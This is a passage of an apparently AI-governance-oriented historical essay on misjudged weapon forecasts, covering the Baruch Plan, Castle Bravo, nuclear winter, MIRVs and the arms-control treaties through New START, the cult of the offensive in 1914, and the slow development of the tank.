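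Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would have to destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, so the United States would disarm first. Neither side accepted the other's order. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which had the effect of a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin had also committed himself to building his own bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

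Groves's forecast still did some harm. Baruch and his advisers believed that if the talks failed, America would dominate in atomic weapons for decades, so they had little reason to offer more. A forecast of four years would have made failure look much worse to them, though probably not to Stalin.

The scientists were also wrong about *denaturing*, which Oppenheimer's plan relied on. It meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make the fuel useless in a bomb. Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea within weeks, and it has never worked as Oppenheimer hoped.

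The talks dragged on until the Soviet test of 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. In 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites but doesn't own them.

### Castle Bravo

With no agreement in place, both countries built hydrogen bombs, which get much of their energy from joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. According to Ord, the designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, more than 1,000 times the Hiroshima bomb. Other accounts put the prediction at 6 million tons, which would make the explosion two and a half times as large as expected.

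The mistake concerned the lithium in the fuel, which comes in two natural forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy kind of hydrogen that fuses with other hydrogen and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the other form, lithium-7, to contribute nothing, and they had removed much of it. But a fast enough neutron can also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The explosion was full of fast neutrons, and the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

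The blast threw part of the reef into the air as radioactive dust, which the wind carried over inhabited islands about a hundred miles away and over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 of its crew developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. Frisch and Peierls had foreseen deaths downwind fourteen years earlier, but only several miles away. They were thinking of a bomb equal to a thousand tons of dynamite, and Bravo was roughly ten thousand times as powerful.

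Ord uses Bravo to question a calculation from 1942. That summer the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took the danger seriously, and further calculations persuaded the group, including Teller, that it could not happen. They were right, but the only people who checked were a few scientists who wanted the bomb for their country and could not show the work to outsiders. Ord thinks they needed to be more than 99 per cent sure that they had made no major error, and experts at Los Alamos later made one in the Bravo calculation, which they had spent longer on. The comparison is not exact, because a calculation with a large enough safety margin can survive a threefold error, but it is still a good argument for asking a separate team to check.

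### Nuclear winter

The physicists of the 1940s thought about blast, heat and radiation, but not about smoke. In 1983 a group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, proposed that the smoke could be worse than the explosions. Burning cities would send up huge quantities of soot. Sunlight would warm the soot and lift it above the clouds, where no rain could wash it out, and it would block part of the sunlight for years. Crops would fail even in countries that had no part in the war. The scientists called this *nuclear winter*.

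If they were right, a country could attack first, face no retaliation, and still starve. Neither Brodie nor the war planners had considered that, although the firestorms of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo had shown how cities burn.

Scientists mostly accept that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, but they still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. That depends on how many cities burn, how much fuel modern cities contain and how high the smoke rises. A 2022 study estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos had simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that little soot would rise high enough to matter. In 2025 the US National Academies reviewed the research and found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the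 harvests. Ord regards human extinction as a real possibility, though he accepts that nobody knows how severe the cooling would be or how long it would last.

### Forecasts that were too gloomy

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time. By the end of the 1970s there were about seven, and today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

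Kennedy's number was a warning about what might happen if governments did nothing. As with the shelters and evacuations of 1939, fear led governments to act, which helped to make the forecast wrong. Most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which those without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, because both then wanted to keep the number of nuclear states down.

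Many people also expected nuclear war. Zaidi and Dafoe write that in late 1945 and 1946 people commonly believed any future major war would be atomic and would kill millions. In December 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The race continued, but no bomb went off in an attack or by accident. Fischhoff observed that the peaceful 1960s could disprove only a forecast made with 100 per cent certainty, and Snow's was close to that.

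### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

Frisch, Peierls and Brodie would have credited deterrence, meaning that countries hold back because they fear nuclear retaliation. This fits the United States and the Soviet Union, which were bitter enemies for four decades and never fought each other openly on a large scale. It works less well for wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States lost tens of thousands of soldiers in Korea and again in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon, though its leaders had to consider what the Soviet Union might do for its allies. Israel's nuclear weapons also did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking in 1973, and Britain's did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982.

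Scholars such as Nina Tannenwald explain these cases by a *taboo*, a shared feeling that using nuclear weapons is so wrong that leaders hardly consider it. A taboo could explain both restraint towards enemies with no bomb and why such enemies felt safe enough to attack. But the taboo was weak at first and must have developed gradually. In a 1947 poll that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, a majority of Americans were willing to begin an atomic war. Moral feeling is also hard to distinguish from practical judgment, since generals in Korea and Vietnam often lacked good targets for an atomic bomb.

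The remaining explanation is luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped small warning charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. He was right, but he could not have been sure. A believer in deterrence can reply that men like Petrov hesitated because they knew what would follow.

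Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war were the same every year. If it were 5 per cent, the chance of 80 years without one would be under 2 per cent, so the yearly risk was probably lower than that. But the chance would be about 45 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent, and about 92 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent. We can't tell much from the record about which of these two is closer to the truth, though the difference matters greatly for planning the next century. Deterrence, taboo and luck may all have played a part, in proportions that probably changed over the decades.

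### What the early warnings changed

Szilard tried hardest to act on what he foresaw. He began by asking other physicists, in early 1939, not to publish their work on the chain reaction. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Grace blames the French papers for starting several countries' bomb programmes.

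Szilard had more success after that, though at first officials gave little help. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a government committee on uranium showed no interest in controlling information in April 1940, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. They did, and Szilard persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, so they depended on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Yet Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed, so Fermi's paper might not have helped them either. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that it was so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered.

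Secrecy was least effective against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies had a summary of the British MAUD report by September 1941, about when American scientists got it. Soviet physicists had already guessed that an American project existed, because well-known physicists had disappeared from the journals. Hatz finds that writers on AI interpret this history differently. Grace gives Szilard some credit for making physicists more careful, Ord stresses how fast the secrets leaked, and Zaidi and Dafoe stress how secrecy damaged the government's own thinking.

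Szilard's best-known success was the letter to Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. It led to a committee, but for three years the American programme moved slowly and spent only about $15 million. The British work that Frisch and Peierls had started had more effect than the letter. The head of the American committee filed away the British MAUD report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence pressed for a much larger effort. The United States spent $1.8 billion over the next three years. Ord thinks that without British help, the Americans would very likely not have had a bomb before the war ended.

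Warnings that urged governments to build the bomb had far more effect than warnings about what would come afterwards, because building it gave each government something it wanted immediately, while Bohr and the Franck committee were asking leaders to give up an advantage in return for safety later. Ord concludes that the scientists saw the main issues clearly and had some notable successes, but did not obviously do good overall. Spies passed the scientists' secret laboratory work to the Soviet Union, which helped it build its own bomb sooner.

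Most of the bomb's makers had joined because they feared Germany would build it first. Ord considers that reasonable given what they knew. Germany had begun early and had the industrial strength to build a bomb, but its leaders had driven out many of its best physicists and never backed the project on the scale it needed. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

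## Did missiles with several warheads make the countries that built them less secure?

During the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union came to rely less on bombers and more on missiles. They kept most of their long-range missiles in *silos*, hardened shafts in the ground, and nearly every missile could attack only one target. The United States then developed the MIRV, which let a single missile attack several. The government deployed it even though officials had worked out beforehand that the Soviet Union would copy it and that the copies would threaten American silos.

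### How a MIRV works and why the United States wanted it

A missile with MIRVs has a small final stage called the *bus*. After the main rockets burn out, the bus coasts through space and releases its warheads one at a time. It changes its speed and direction slightly before each release, so each warhead falls on a different target. Earlier missiles with several warheads only scattered them around one target.

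*Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum (Spiers, 1970), gave MIRVs two roles: hitting more targets and getting through missile defences. The Soviet Union had begun building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow in the mid-1960s, and by 1970 the system had 64 launchers. If each launcher stopped one warhead, an attacker would need 65 single-warhead missiles to get one warhead through, but only seven missiles with ten warheads each.

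MIRVs were also cheap for what they added. The United States had stopped building silos at 1,054, and MIRVs could double or triple the number of warheads without new silos. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the 1968 budget, recommended spending $3.2 billion over five years on Poseidon missiles with MIRVs for 31 submarines. McNamara also wanted MIRVs on 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos.

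The Americans first tested a MIRV in August 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, the Soviet Union started testing in the summer of 1973 and deploying in 1974. Kieninger puts the first American deployment a year or two later than 1970, but either way the American lead was short.

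### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires all 1,000 would destroy about 800 silos. The attacker would then have no missiles left and the victim would have about 200, so attacking first leaves a country worse off than its opponent.

If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo by firing only 200 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, so the attack destroys 960 of the 1,000 silos on average.

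| Warheads on each missile | Missiles fired | Warheads per silo | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 667 | 2 | 333 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 2 | 800 | 40 |

The result changes because a missile with one warhead destroys, on average, less than one enemy missile, while a missile with ten can destroy several. A missile with ten warheads is also a more valuable target, since destroying it removes all ten. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, called the silo-based MIRV a "good killer, but not a good survivor".

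This creates a *first-strike incentive*, the advantage a state would gain by attacking an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used. In a crisis, the incentive is dangerous even if neither government wants a war. Each knows that it will have 800 missiles left if it fires first and 40 if its opponent does, and each knows that the other has made the same calculation.

The model leaves out any submarines and bombers the victim may have. It also leaves out the possibility that the victim will *launch on warning*, firing its missiles while the attacker's are still in the air, so that the warheads hit empty silos. The blast and debris from the first warhead may also wreck the second. If that halved the second warhead's chance of success, 120 missiles would survive instead of 40. And failures may not be independent, since an error in the guidance system could make both warheads miss the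 same silo. Nobody could test an attack on a thousand silos in advance.

### Who gave warning

McNamara had recommended deploying MIRVs, but he also saw their danger. Kieninger writes that McNamara and the State Department opposed the programme because it would force the Soviets to build MIRVs too. That is hard to reconcile with McNamara's budget advice. In January 1968 he told President Lyndon Johnson that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, could destroy the Minutemen in their silos. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who worked on arms control, believed that Johnson would have been willing to propose a ban that autumn. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia kept the talks from starting.

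Under President Richard Nixon, the main advocate of a ban was Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In the spring of 1969 he proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no more missile launchers, no MIRVs and no new missile defences. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* record his estimate that 79 per cent of America's silo-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 with the freeze, compared with 44 per cent without any agreement.

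At a meeting with Nixon that June, Smith said that if both countries had MIRVs in ten years, "we will both be worse off", because Soviet missiles could lift much heavier loads than American ones. His agency calculated that by 1978, 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minutemen. In March 1970 Spiers predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 3,300 warheads able to destroy silos by the end of the decade. It added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles from 1974, or roughly 3,000 by the end of 1979. The officials were about right on the number of warheads, though they may have overestimated their accuracy.

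Others made the same case in public. Carl Kaysen, a former White House adviser, told a Senate committee in March 1969 that failing to ban MIRVs and ABMs would lead to a more dangerous arms race. In June, 45 members of Congress warned that once MIRV testing was complete and large-scale ABM deployment had begun, "the nuclear genie will be out of the bottle." Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, called for a pause in testing, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for his resolution against further deployments.

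### Why the warnings failed

Part of the answer is that the military wanted what MIRVs could do. When Nixon asked why they were important, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied, "Targets" (State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*). The Joint Chiefs' representative told the review group that a ban would mean controlling technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that controlling technology was the whole point of arms control.

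They also disagreed about whether the United States could detect cheating. Satellites and radar could observe a missile test but could not count the warheads inside a deployed missile, so a ban had to stop MIRVs before either side finished testing them. The Joint Chiefs doubted that the United States could detect secret tests. Smith pointed out that these doubts did not come from the intelligence officials who would have to do the monitoring, and that those officials were confident.

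Delay helped the Joint Chiefs. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its silo missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the following year. A test ban after those flights would have left the Americans with a working weapon and the Soviets without one.

Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted to keep that lead. They had no hope of regaining the large advantage in missile numbers America had in 1962, so they looked for one in technology. But Congress wanted a ban, and in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected the Soviets to reject. The American proposal banned testing and deployment and required inspectors on Soviet soil, but allowed production, which America still needed. The Soviets, who still needed to test, responded with a proposal that allowed testing but banned production and deployment, with no inspectors.

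The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later wrote that the Americans wanted to keep MIRVs and hid this by demanding inspections they knew Moscow could not accept. Dobrynin had his own side to defend, but Kissinger partly supported this account in his memoirs, writing that the American offer would give the government "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations." Michael Krepon, an American arms-control specialist, quotes both men in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

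Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a serious offer. Nixon did not let Smith present his freeze, and the Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks in 1969. American intelligence had already seen early signs of a Soviet MIRV programme, so an agreement would have had to come quickly.

### What the 1972 agreement limited

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union with about 1,600. Neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry.

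The ABM Treaty removed one of the main reasons for having MIRVs, since a missile no longer needed many warheads to get past a defence that could not grow. But by then the United States was deploying them, and they now also made up for the Soviet Union's larger number of launchers. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700.

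Kissinger assured senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last for the life of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The lead did last, but a country can have more warheads in total and still have most of its land-based missiles exposed to a first strike.

Smith had warned in the summer of 1969 that if an agreement left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels." The launcher freeze did this, because the easiest way for each country to add to its force was now to put more warheads on each launcher.

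### Kissinger's regret

In March 1973 Kissinger told the chief American negotiator that it would do no good if the Soviets built MIRVs as good as America's, because this "just makes it a first strike world again." That spring he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, under a proposal that let the United States keep the ones it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately admitted that he found the American position embarrassingly cynical.

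In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs, which was far too high a limit to protect the silos. On 3 December, Kissinger told reporters at a background briefing that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world". In 1979 he told a Senate committee that if the two countries could have avoided developing MIRVs, "we would both be better off", which was close to what Smith had said ten years earlier.

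Krepon's Arms Control Wonk article points to a memorandum of 13 July 1970 in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would endanger American silos. This is evidence against the failure of foresight that Kissinger's 1974 remark suggests. Nixon saw what was probably the same memorandum on 24 July. According to the source note in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*, he called it "a very thoughtful paper" and suggested that very few people see it.

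Nixon and Kissinger therefore went ahead with MIRVs even though their advisers, and Kissinger himself, had described the effect. They misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up, but a more accurate forecast would probably not have changed their decision, because the danger was several years off and the benefits were immediate. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and MIRVs were the main American response. People can foresee a danger and still accept it, in which case the way to prevent it is to change what they stand to gain.

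### How much harm did MIRVs do?

In June 1969, Nixon raised the best objection to worries about a Soviet first strike. He asked how anyone could talk of one if the United States could still destroy a large part of the Soviet Union after being attacked. Melvin Laird, his defense secretary, replied that the country would have to rely on its bombers.

It could also rely on submarines, which an enemy could not reliably find once they were at sea. By the mid-1970s the United States had 496 Poseidon missiles on its submarines, usually with about ten warheads each, along with 160 older missiles. It also had about 250 bombers. If only half the Poseidons were at sea during an attack, about 2,500 warheads would survive on them alone. On this view, no sane government would invite retaliation on that scale to destroy some silos, so deterrence stayed stable throughout, and MIRVs did harm mostly by wasting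 money and causing needless fear.

The danger came from accurate MIRVs in vulnerable silos. On submarines, MIRVs may even have helped deterrence. Laird and his deputy told Nixon that the Poseidon could not threaten silos, because submarines could not determine their own position precisely enough. Its warheads were useful mainly for retaliation, and having more of them made a retaliatory strike harder for a missile defence to stop.

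Submarines did not reassure Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a book about his career, describes his fear that American leaders would back down in a crisis. A president who had lost the silos could hit few targets accurately, and attacking Soviet cities would lead the Soviets to destroy American ones. Such a retreat is possible, but Soviet leaders would have had to bet their country on a president's restraint after an attack that killed millions of Americans. They would also have needed accurate missiles, and the researcher Pavel Podvig argued in 2008, from Soviet records, that those of the 1970s were not accurate enough for such an attack.

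The Soviet Union may have lost more security than the United States, because it kept a larger share of its warheads in silos and fewer of its submarines at sea. Both countries also had more reason to plan to launch their missiles on warning of an attack, which protects the missiles if the attack is real but makes a false alarm, like the one Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983, far more dangerous. MIRVs probably made both countries somewhat less secure, though much less so than the arithmetic for silos alone implies.

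### From START II to the end of New START

In January 1993, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, a treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but not on submarine-launched ones. The US Senate approved it in 1996. Russia's parliament followed in 2000, but made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The next day, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, and the ban never took effect. Spiers had written in 1970 that limits on MIRVs and on missile defences were inseparable.

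The United States still reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, finishing in 2014, while Russia kept MIRVs on many of its own. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, allowed MIRVs but limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had offered to keep observing its main limits during negotiations, but President Donald Trump rejected the offer (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Lewis and Stein mention reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026).

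That period has passed, and no treaty now limits how many warheads either country puts on its missiles. MIRVs make this more urgent because a government can load stored warheads onto its existing missiles much faster than it can build new missiles. Trump wants a new agreement to include China. According to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

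The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Daryl Kimball, the association's head, wants the three countries, Britain and France to pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers.

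## Why do well-informed people misjudge new weapons?

Nixon's advisers were unusual in predicting fairly accurately what MIRVs would do. Admiral Holtzendorff, the RAF's Air Staff and General Groves each knew more about their weapon than almost anyone else but were still badly wrong about its consequences, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Historians and political scientists have also blamed the interests of armed forces, failure to consider how enemies adapt, the absence of other things a weapon needs, false hopes that an enemy will show restraint, and uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

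### Institutional interest and the cult of the offensive

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) made the best-known argument that armed forces believe what suits them. He argued that before the First World War, European soldiers and civilians came to think attackers had the advantage just as rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways were strengthening defenders. Germany's chancellor expected the war to be a "brief storm".

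Some of the reasoning was very poor. Foch offered a mathematical proof that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man can fire ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more.

The surplus grows, but the ratio stays at two to one, and Foch's calculation leaves out how easy each side is to hit. Suppose one bullet in 100 hits a man crossing open ground, and one in 1,000 hits a man in a trench. The attackers lose ten men a minute at the slow rate of fire and 100 at the fast rate, while the defenders' losses rise from two a minute to 20. If the attackers need five minutes to cross, the faster rifles raise the attackers' losses from about 50 men to nearly 500.

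Van Evera thinks the belief that attacking was easy helped to cause the First World War. If attacking is easy, a small lead in mobilising can decide who takes territory. Each government then has a reason to mobilise before its rival and to hide its plans, and a reason to fight soon if the rival is growing stronger. MIRVs later gave governments with missiles in silos a similar reason to strike first, but in 1914 the reason rested on a mistake about how easy attacking was.

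Jack Snyder, another political scientist, argued that armies made this mistake because attacking served their own interests, according to Knowledge Should Be Free's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a reader's detailed notes on his 1984 article. Attacking lets a general staff plan the opening of a war in advance, keeps diplomats out of the way, and promises a short victory that raises the army's prestige. Armies therefore prefer it, and they get their way when civilians don't understand or control military planning.

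France is Snyder's best case, because its doctrine changed with its politics. In the 1880s the army got on fairly well with its civilian ministers, and its plans mixed attack and defence. The Dreyfus Affair, a scandal over the wrongful conviction of a Jewish officer for treason, destroyed the trust between them. The government cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more of the fighting. Most people thought short-service soldiers were fit only to defend, so officers who wanted longer service had good reason to insist on attacking. In 1911 General Joseph Joffre helped push out a commander who wanted to hold the Belgian frontier with reservists. Joffre then took his place, adopted an all-out offensive, and by 1913 had won back three-year service.

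According to Snyder, the German general staff rigged its own tests. War games around 1900 had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. When Austria-Hungary asked for more help against Russia in 1912, the staff played a game with unrealistically few German defenders in the west, and the French broke through. This result supported the staff's existing plan to attack France first.

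Keir Lieber presents the strongest challenge in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argues from newer evidence that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. If he is right, they did not misjudge modern war. Snyder and Lieber continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). Lieber's case concerns Germany, so it largely doesn't address the French evidence.

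Others have defended the offensive itself. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that countries needed to attack to save their allies. Russia's planning partly supports him, since General Yuri Danilov wanted to invade East Prussia to keep Germany from defeating France. But another group of generals wanted to attack Austria-Hungary, and no civilian made the army choose, so Russia attacked both countries with too few men on each front. Some historians also find the stress on morale sensible, because modern fire had made the last few hundred metres of an attack so frightening that only highly motivated troops could cross them, whatever weapons they carried.

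Institutional interest is an even better explanation for misjudgments of the bomber than for those made by the armies of 1914, since Tami Davis Biddle showed how much the RAF's independence depended on the claim that bombing could win wars. It is a poor explanation for misjudgments of the submarine. The German navy could have asked for more money before 1914 by making grand claims for its submarines, but it thought little of them. Jellicoe wanted more destroyers, and warning that submarines would attack merchant ships would have strengthened his case, but he told Churchill that the danger didn't exist. Both navies cared most about battleships, which may explain why they neglected submarines, but it doesn't explain why Churchill expected Germany to spare merchant crews.

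### Forgetting that the enemy will adapt

Forecasters usually overstate a new weapon's effect when they measure it against an enemy that hasn't yet responded. The most developed theory of why comes from the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues in *Military Power* (2006) that *force employment*, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment, has mattered more in modern land battles than the equipment itself.

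By 1914, he writes, firepower had made it suicidal to move in large groups across open ground. By 1918 armies had found methods for surviving it, which he calls the *modern system*. Soldiers spread out, hide and use cover. One group fires to keep the enemy's heads down while another moves. Small units choose their own way forward, and infantry, artillery and tanks support one another. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves behind them. These methods are hard to learn, and many armies never master them.

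Between two armies that have mastered the modern system, a new weapon therefore changes much less than its range and accuracy suggest. An army that hasn't mastered it suffers the weapon's full effect, which grows with each generation of weapons. The same missile can seem superb or disappointing depending on which army it is fired at. Officers before 1914 faced this problem when they tried to learn about machine guns from colonial battles. The historian Jeremy Black, quoted in War on the Rocks, made a similar point about cavalry when he remarked that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry".

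The tank's reputation shows how easily observers can credit or blame technology for the effects of skill. In the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, guided missiles destroyed so many tanks that experts declared the tank obsolete. In 1991 American tanks crossed the Iraqi desert with hardly any losses, and writers called them invincible. Before the 1991 war, the closest forecast of American casualties was more than twice the real number, and most forecasts were over ten times too high. Stephen Biddle blames these errors on methods that count weapons but leave out how well each side uses them.

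Heavy losses don't prove that a weapon is obsolete. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) points out that Britain won the Battle of Amiens in August 1918 despite losing 98 per cent of its tanks in four days. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of the year, because factories kept replacing them.

According to the same article, artillery caused about two casualties for every hundred shells in the First World War, three in the Second and eight in Ukraine up to the summer of 2023. Stephen Biddle calls this a slow, steady rise. A fourfold increase is modest for a century in which shells became guided and drones began to find the targets. The last figure depends on Ukraine's count of Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85 per cent of them.

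One weakness of the theory is that a critic can nearly always find bad tactics in an army that lost. Stephen Biddle guards against this by defining the parts of the modern system without reference to who won any battle. He also limits the theory to fighting on land, so it doesn't cover war at sea, the bombing of cities or nuclear weapons.

The wider point about adaptation still holds at sea, where Holtzendorff expected the British to keep using their ships in the same way while he sank them, but they switched to convoys. Some errors, though, were about nature and involved no enemy. The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked how lithium-7 would react, and the physicists of the 1940s overlooked the smoke from burning cities.

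### The tank

Other forecasts go wrong because a weapon arrives long before the other things it needs to be effective. The British built the tank to crush barbed wire and cross trenches under machine-gun fire. They first used it on the Somme on 15 September 1916, when roughly a third of their fifty or so tanks broke down or got stuck before reaching the starting line. A tank moved at walking pace, engine fumes filled the crew compartment, and the crew had to send messages by pigeon or on foot.

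At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, the British used more than 400 tanks on firm ground. The British artillery opened fire without the usual ranging shots, so the Germans had no warning. In one day the attackers advanced up to five miles, breaking through defences that had taken the Germans months to build. Church bells rang in England to celebrate. But nearly half of the fighting tanks were out of action by evening, many from breakdowns or falling into ditches. The cavalry could not exploit the gap, and no other force could move fast enough to do so. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked with almost no tanks and soon recovered most of the ground.

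British tanks and infantry also barely knew how to work together. Harvey (2024), in *Tanks and Storm Troopers*, finds that in June 1918 one tank battalion trained with a Canadian division for one day, and another trained with a British division for four. The 5th Division had never trained with tanks before it attacked beside them that August. Tank and infantry officers often first met an hour or two before an attack. Under Tank Corps instructions, tanks were to take a position and infantry were to follow and occupy it, so tanks often got too far ahead and the Germans captured them.

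The Germans solved the same problem mostly with new infantry tactics. Their storm battalions combined light machine guns, mortars, flamethrowers and small cannon in one unit. A regimental, battalion or even company commander could generally decide when to send them in, without asking a headquarters far behind the front. Many of their machine guns were captured British Lewis guns. Under a British manual of 1918, the Lewis gun stayed out of the first wave of an attack and was mainly a weapon for defending captured ground.

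Britain continued to lead after the war. In 1927 the army assembled an experimental force of tanks, armoured cars, motorised infantry and artillery on Salisbury Plain. It did well in exercises against larger conventional units, but the army broke it up the following year. In 1931 a British officer directed a tank brigade largely by radio. The army had little money and an empire to police, and its tank enthusiasts confused the debate by asking for formations almost entirely of tanks.

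German officers followed the British trials closely. The Versailles treaty had forbidden Germany to own tanks, so the army tested them secretly in the Soviet Union. In 1935 it formed three *panzer divisions*, in which tanks, motorised infantry, engineers and artillery trained together.

When Germany attacked in the west in May 1940, it had about 2,400 tanks, and more than half were light models with only machine guns or a small cannon. France alone had around 3,000, many with thicker armour and better guns. But most French tanks had no radio, and in many, one man had to command, load and fire. The French had also spread a large share of their tanks among the infantry, while the Germans concentrated theirs and sent most of them through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, which French commanders had thought a large armoured force could not cross quickly.

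German infantry and engineers began the decisive crossing of the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May in rubber boats, without tanks, after aircraft had bombed the French positions for hours. The engineers built a bridge that night, and the tanks crossed it and reached the Channel a week later. Their commanders travelled near the front with radios and could change a plan within minutes, while French headquarters relied on telephones and messengers.

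The French defeat also owed much to the decision to send the best Allied forces into Belgium, away from the main German attack. According to Stephen Biddle, most German planners had expected a long war of attrition rather than the success they achieved. Still, the complements explain well why tanks took so long to become decisive. Someone who predicted in 1916 that tanks would end trench warfare would have been right about the tank's potential but more than twenty years too early.

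### The aircraft carrier

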